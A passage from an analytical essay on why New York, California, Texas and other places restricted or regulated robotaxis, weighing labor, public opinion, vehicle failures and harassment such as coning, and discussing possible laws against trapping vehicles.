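Labor and public opinion were both against robotaxis in New York. In the January poll, more New Yorkers thought robotaxis should be illegal than legal, so the governor may have been responding to voters, organized drivers or both. Labor is the likelier influence, because the union had a clear stake in the result and her spokesperson mentioned support in the legislature but not public opinion. Attacks in other cities could have made New York's politicians worry about similar attacks there, but none of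 the official statements mentions them.

### Massachusetts, Texas and Wuhan

Similarly, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped its plan to legalize driverless ride-hailing after meeting labor leaders. The cars had not had a chance to fail or be attacked in that state either.

Texas took nearly the opposite approach. In 2017 it barred cities from regulating driverless cars, so campaigners could not turn to local governments as they had tried to do elsewhere. In 2025 the legislature required companies to get state authorization before running commercial driverless vehicles, and let the state suspend it if the vehicles endangered the public. The complaints about school buses in Austin came after that law, so Texas added some supervision without first having a crisis like San Francisco's blackout. Legislators also write basic rules because an industry is growing and has few, so a new rule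 is not always a response to an incident.

The order of events in Wuhan makes it easier to separate the effect of drivers' complaints from that of the cars' failures. Apollo Go kept running through two years of resentment from drivers, including their complaints in 2024, but suspended paid rides after the mass stoppage of March 2026. This suggests that the stoppage led to the suspension, though the two events differed greatly in size and Chinese officials may have had reasons that they didn't publish.

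### Laws against interfering with the cars

California's recent laws, AB 1777 and SB 1246, put duties on companies concerning how their driverless cars get out of the way of the police. Neither law makes it an offense to stand in front of a driverless car. The fines in SB 1246 are civil penalties, so a company that violates it does not commit a crime.

Regulators anticipated harassment. Since 2020 the Public Utilities Commission has required each company to describe, in a safety plan, how it will protect passengers from "hostile individuals" outside and inside the car. It judged Waymo's plan complete and reasonable in 2023, but three years later Sherman Watson couldn't get customer service to move his car during an attack. A plan that satisfies the commission doesn't guarantee that passengers will get help. The commission could learn more by requiring companies to report how each call for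 help during an attack ended.

AB 3061, one of the bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made manufacturers report any assault or harassment of a passenger or safety driver. It would not have counted attacks on empty cars, such as most tire slashings, but its records would still have been more useful than the few cases that reach reporters. Of these bills, it comes closest to a response to hostility, because the legislature passed it in the year of the Chinatown fire. The timing alone doesn't show that the fire prompted it, and the bill also covered crashes and traffic violations.

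Existing general laws already cover much of the harassment of driverless cars. California's vandalism law applies to damaging a car, and the state's Vehicle Code forbids tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent. A prosecutor could argue that disabling a robotaxi with a cone is tampering, although a defense lawyer would reply that the cone changed nothing in the car. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offense to put something on a road or interfere with a vehicle on purpose and without a good reason, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. That might cover someone who traps an occupied robotaxi in a fast lane, but probably not someone who puts a cone on an empty one in a quiet street. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is mainly about other matters, above all which company is responsible for how an authorized car drives.

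Existing laws can fall short. In Denver, prosecutors found no crime in trapping and egging Waymos without damaging them. A specific offense of deliberately trapping a vehicle would close this gap. The best version would cover every vehicle, because a woman whose ordinary taxi is boxed in needs as much protection as a woman in a robotaxi. A law for robotaxis alone would also look like a favor to one industry. The offense should require intent to trap the vehicle, so that it doesn't cover pedestrians who cross because they know the car will stop. Penalties could be heavier when a passenger is inside.

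Even a carefully written offense would have drawbacks. Police would depend on footage that the company controls, as they did in Watson's case. Protesters who disable an empty car with a traffic cone could face the same charge as someone who meant to terrify a passenger. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a short, nonviolent blockade deserves more than a traffic fine.

Pedestrian rules have meanwhile become looser, whereas Millard-Ball imagined a future of fences and fines. Since 2023, California police may not stop someone for jaywalking unless there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City has legalized jaywalking. Neither change had much to do with robotaxis. But someone in San Francisco who steps out at a safe distance in front of a robotaxi now runs little risk of a ticket, so the law does less to discourage people from taking advantage of cars that reliably brake.

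Some of the new safety features could also help people who want to stop the cars. SB 1246 requires vehicles with ordinary controls to have an override that lets a firefighter or tow driver shut them down and put them in neutral. Waymo's cars already have one. If strangers learned to use it, they could stop a car without a traffic cone. A forged emergency boundary could clear a neighborhood of robotaxis in two minutes, with far less effort than ordering 50 cars to a dead end. Manufacturers and the state will need to make these tools easy for crews to use and hard for anyone else, which is difficult to do in an emergency.

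### Weighing the explanations

The table gives a judgment of how much each influence contributed to the main decisions in California and New York. "No sign" means that neither the official reasons nor the order of events suggests that the influence contributed.

| Decision | Cars' failures | Labor | Companies | Opinion | Attacks and coning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service approved, 2023 | Considered, set aside | Divided | Possible | No sign | No effect on result |
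| Cruise suspended, 2023 | Main cause | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| AB 1777, 2024 | Main cause | Unclear | Unclear | No sign | No sign |
| SB 1246, 2026 | Main reason given | Strong | Softened the bill | No sign | No sign |
| New York plan withdrawn, 2026 | No sign | Probably main cause | Failed | Possible | No sign |
| New York permit lapsed, 2026 | No sign | Probably main cause | Failed | Possible | No sign |

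Public opinion does not explain California's stricter rules well. Support for driverless cars in San Francisco rose by 23 points between 2023 and 2025, while the state was tightening its rules. People can like the cars and still want stricter rules, but the city's growing support alone is unlikely to have led a lawmaker to write SB 1246.

The companies' own changes seem to have mattered mostly as an argument against regulation. The industry's trade association told legislators that it had trained police and firefighters across the state and that new requirements would disrupt this work. Legislators softened the bill in response to some of its objections. Waymo also withdrew cars from neighborhoods with protests or vandalism, but this does not prevent cars from stalling in a blackout, which is the kind of problem these laws address.

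Hostility could also have had a less direct effect, if some hostile acts entered the official record as failures of the cars and so strengthened the case for regulating the companies. The evidence is weakest on this effect, because people who report a stuck car often can't tell whether someone blocked it. San Francisco's transportation agency had logged about 600 incidents by August 2023, and Safe Street Rebel stopped about ten cars on its best night. If the group had stopped that many every night for a week and every car had been reported, its cones would have accounted for about 70 of those incidents, or 12%. The real share was almost certainly smaller, and the complaints had begun long before the Week of Cone.

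California could soon have better data on why driverless cars get stuck. The DMV now requires companies to report when this happens, and the cars' cameras usually show whether a person was involved. If each report included the cause, the state could separate cars stopped by people placing cones on them from cars stopped by software faults, and legislators would know whether a street needs policing or technical fixes.
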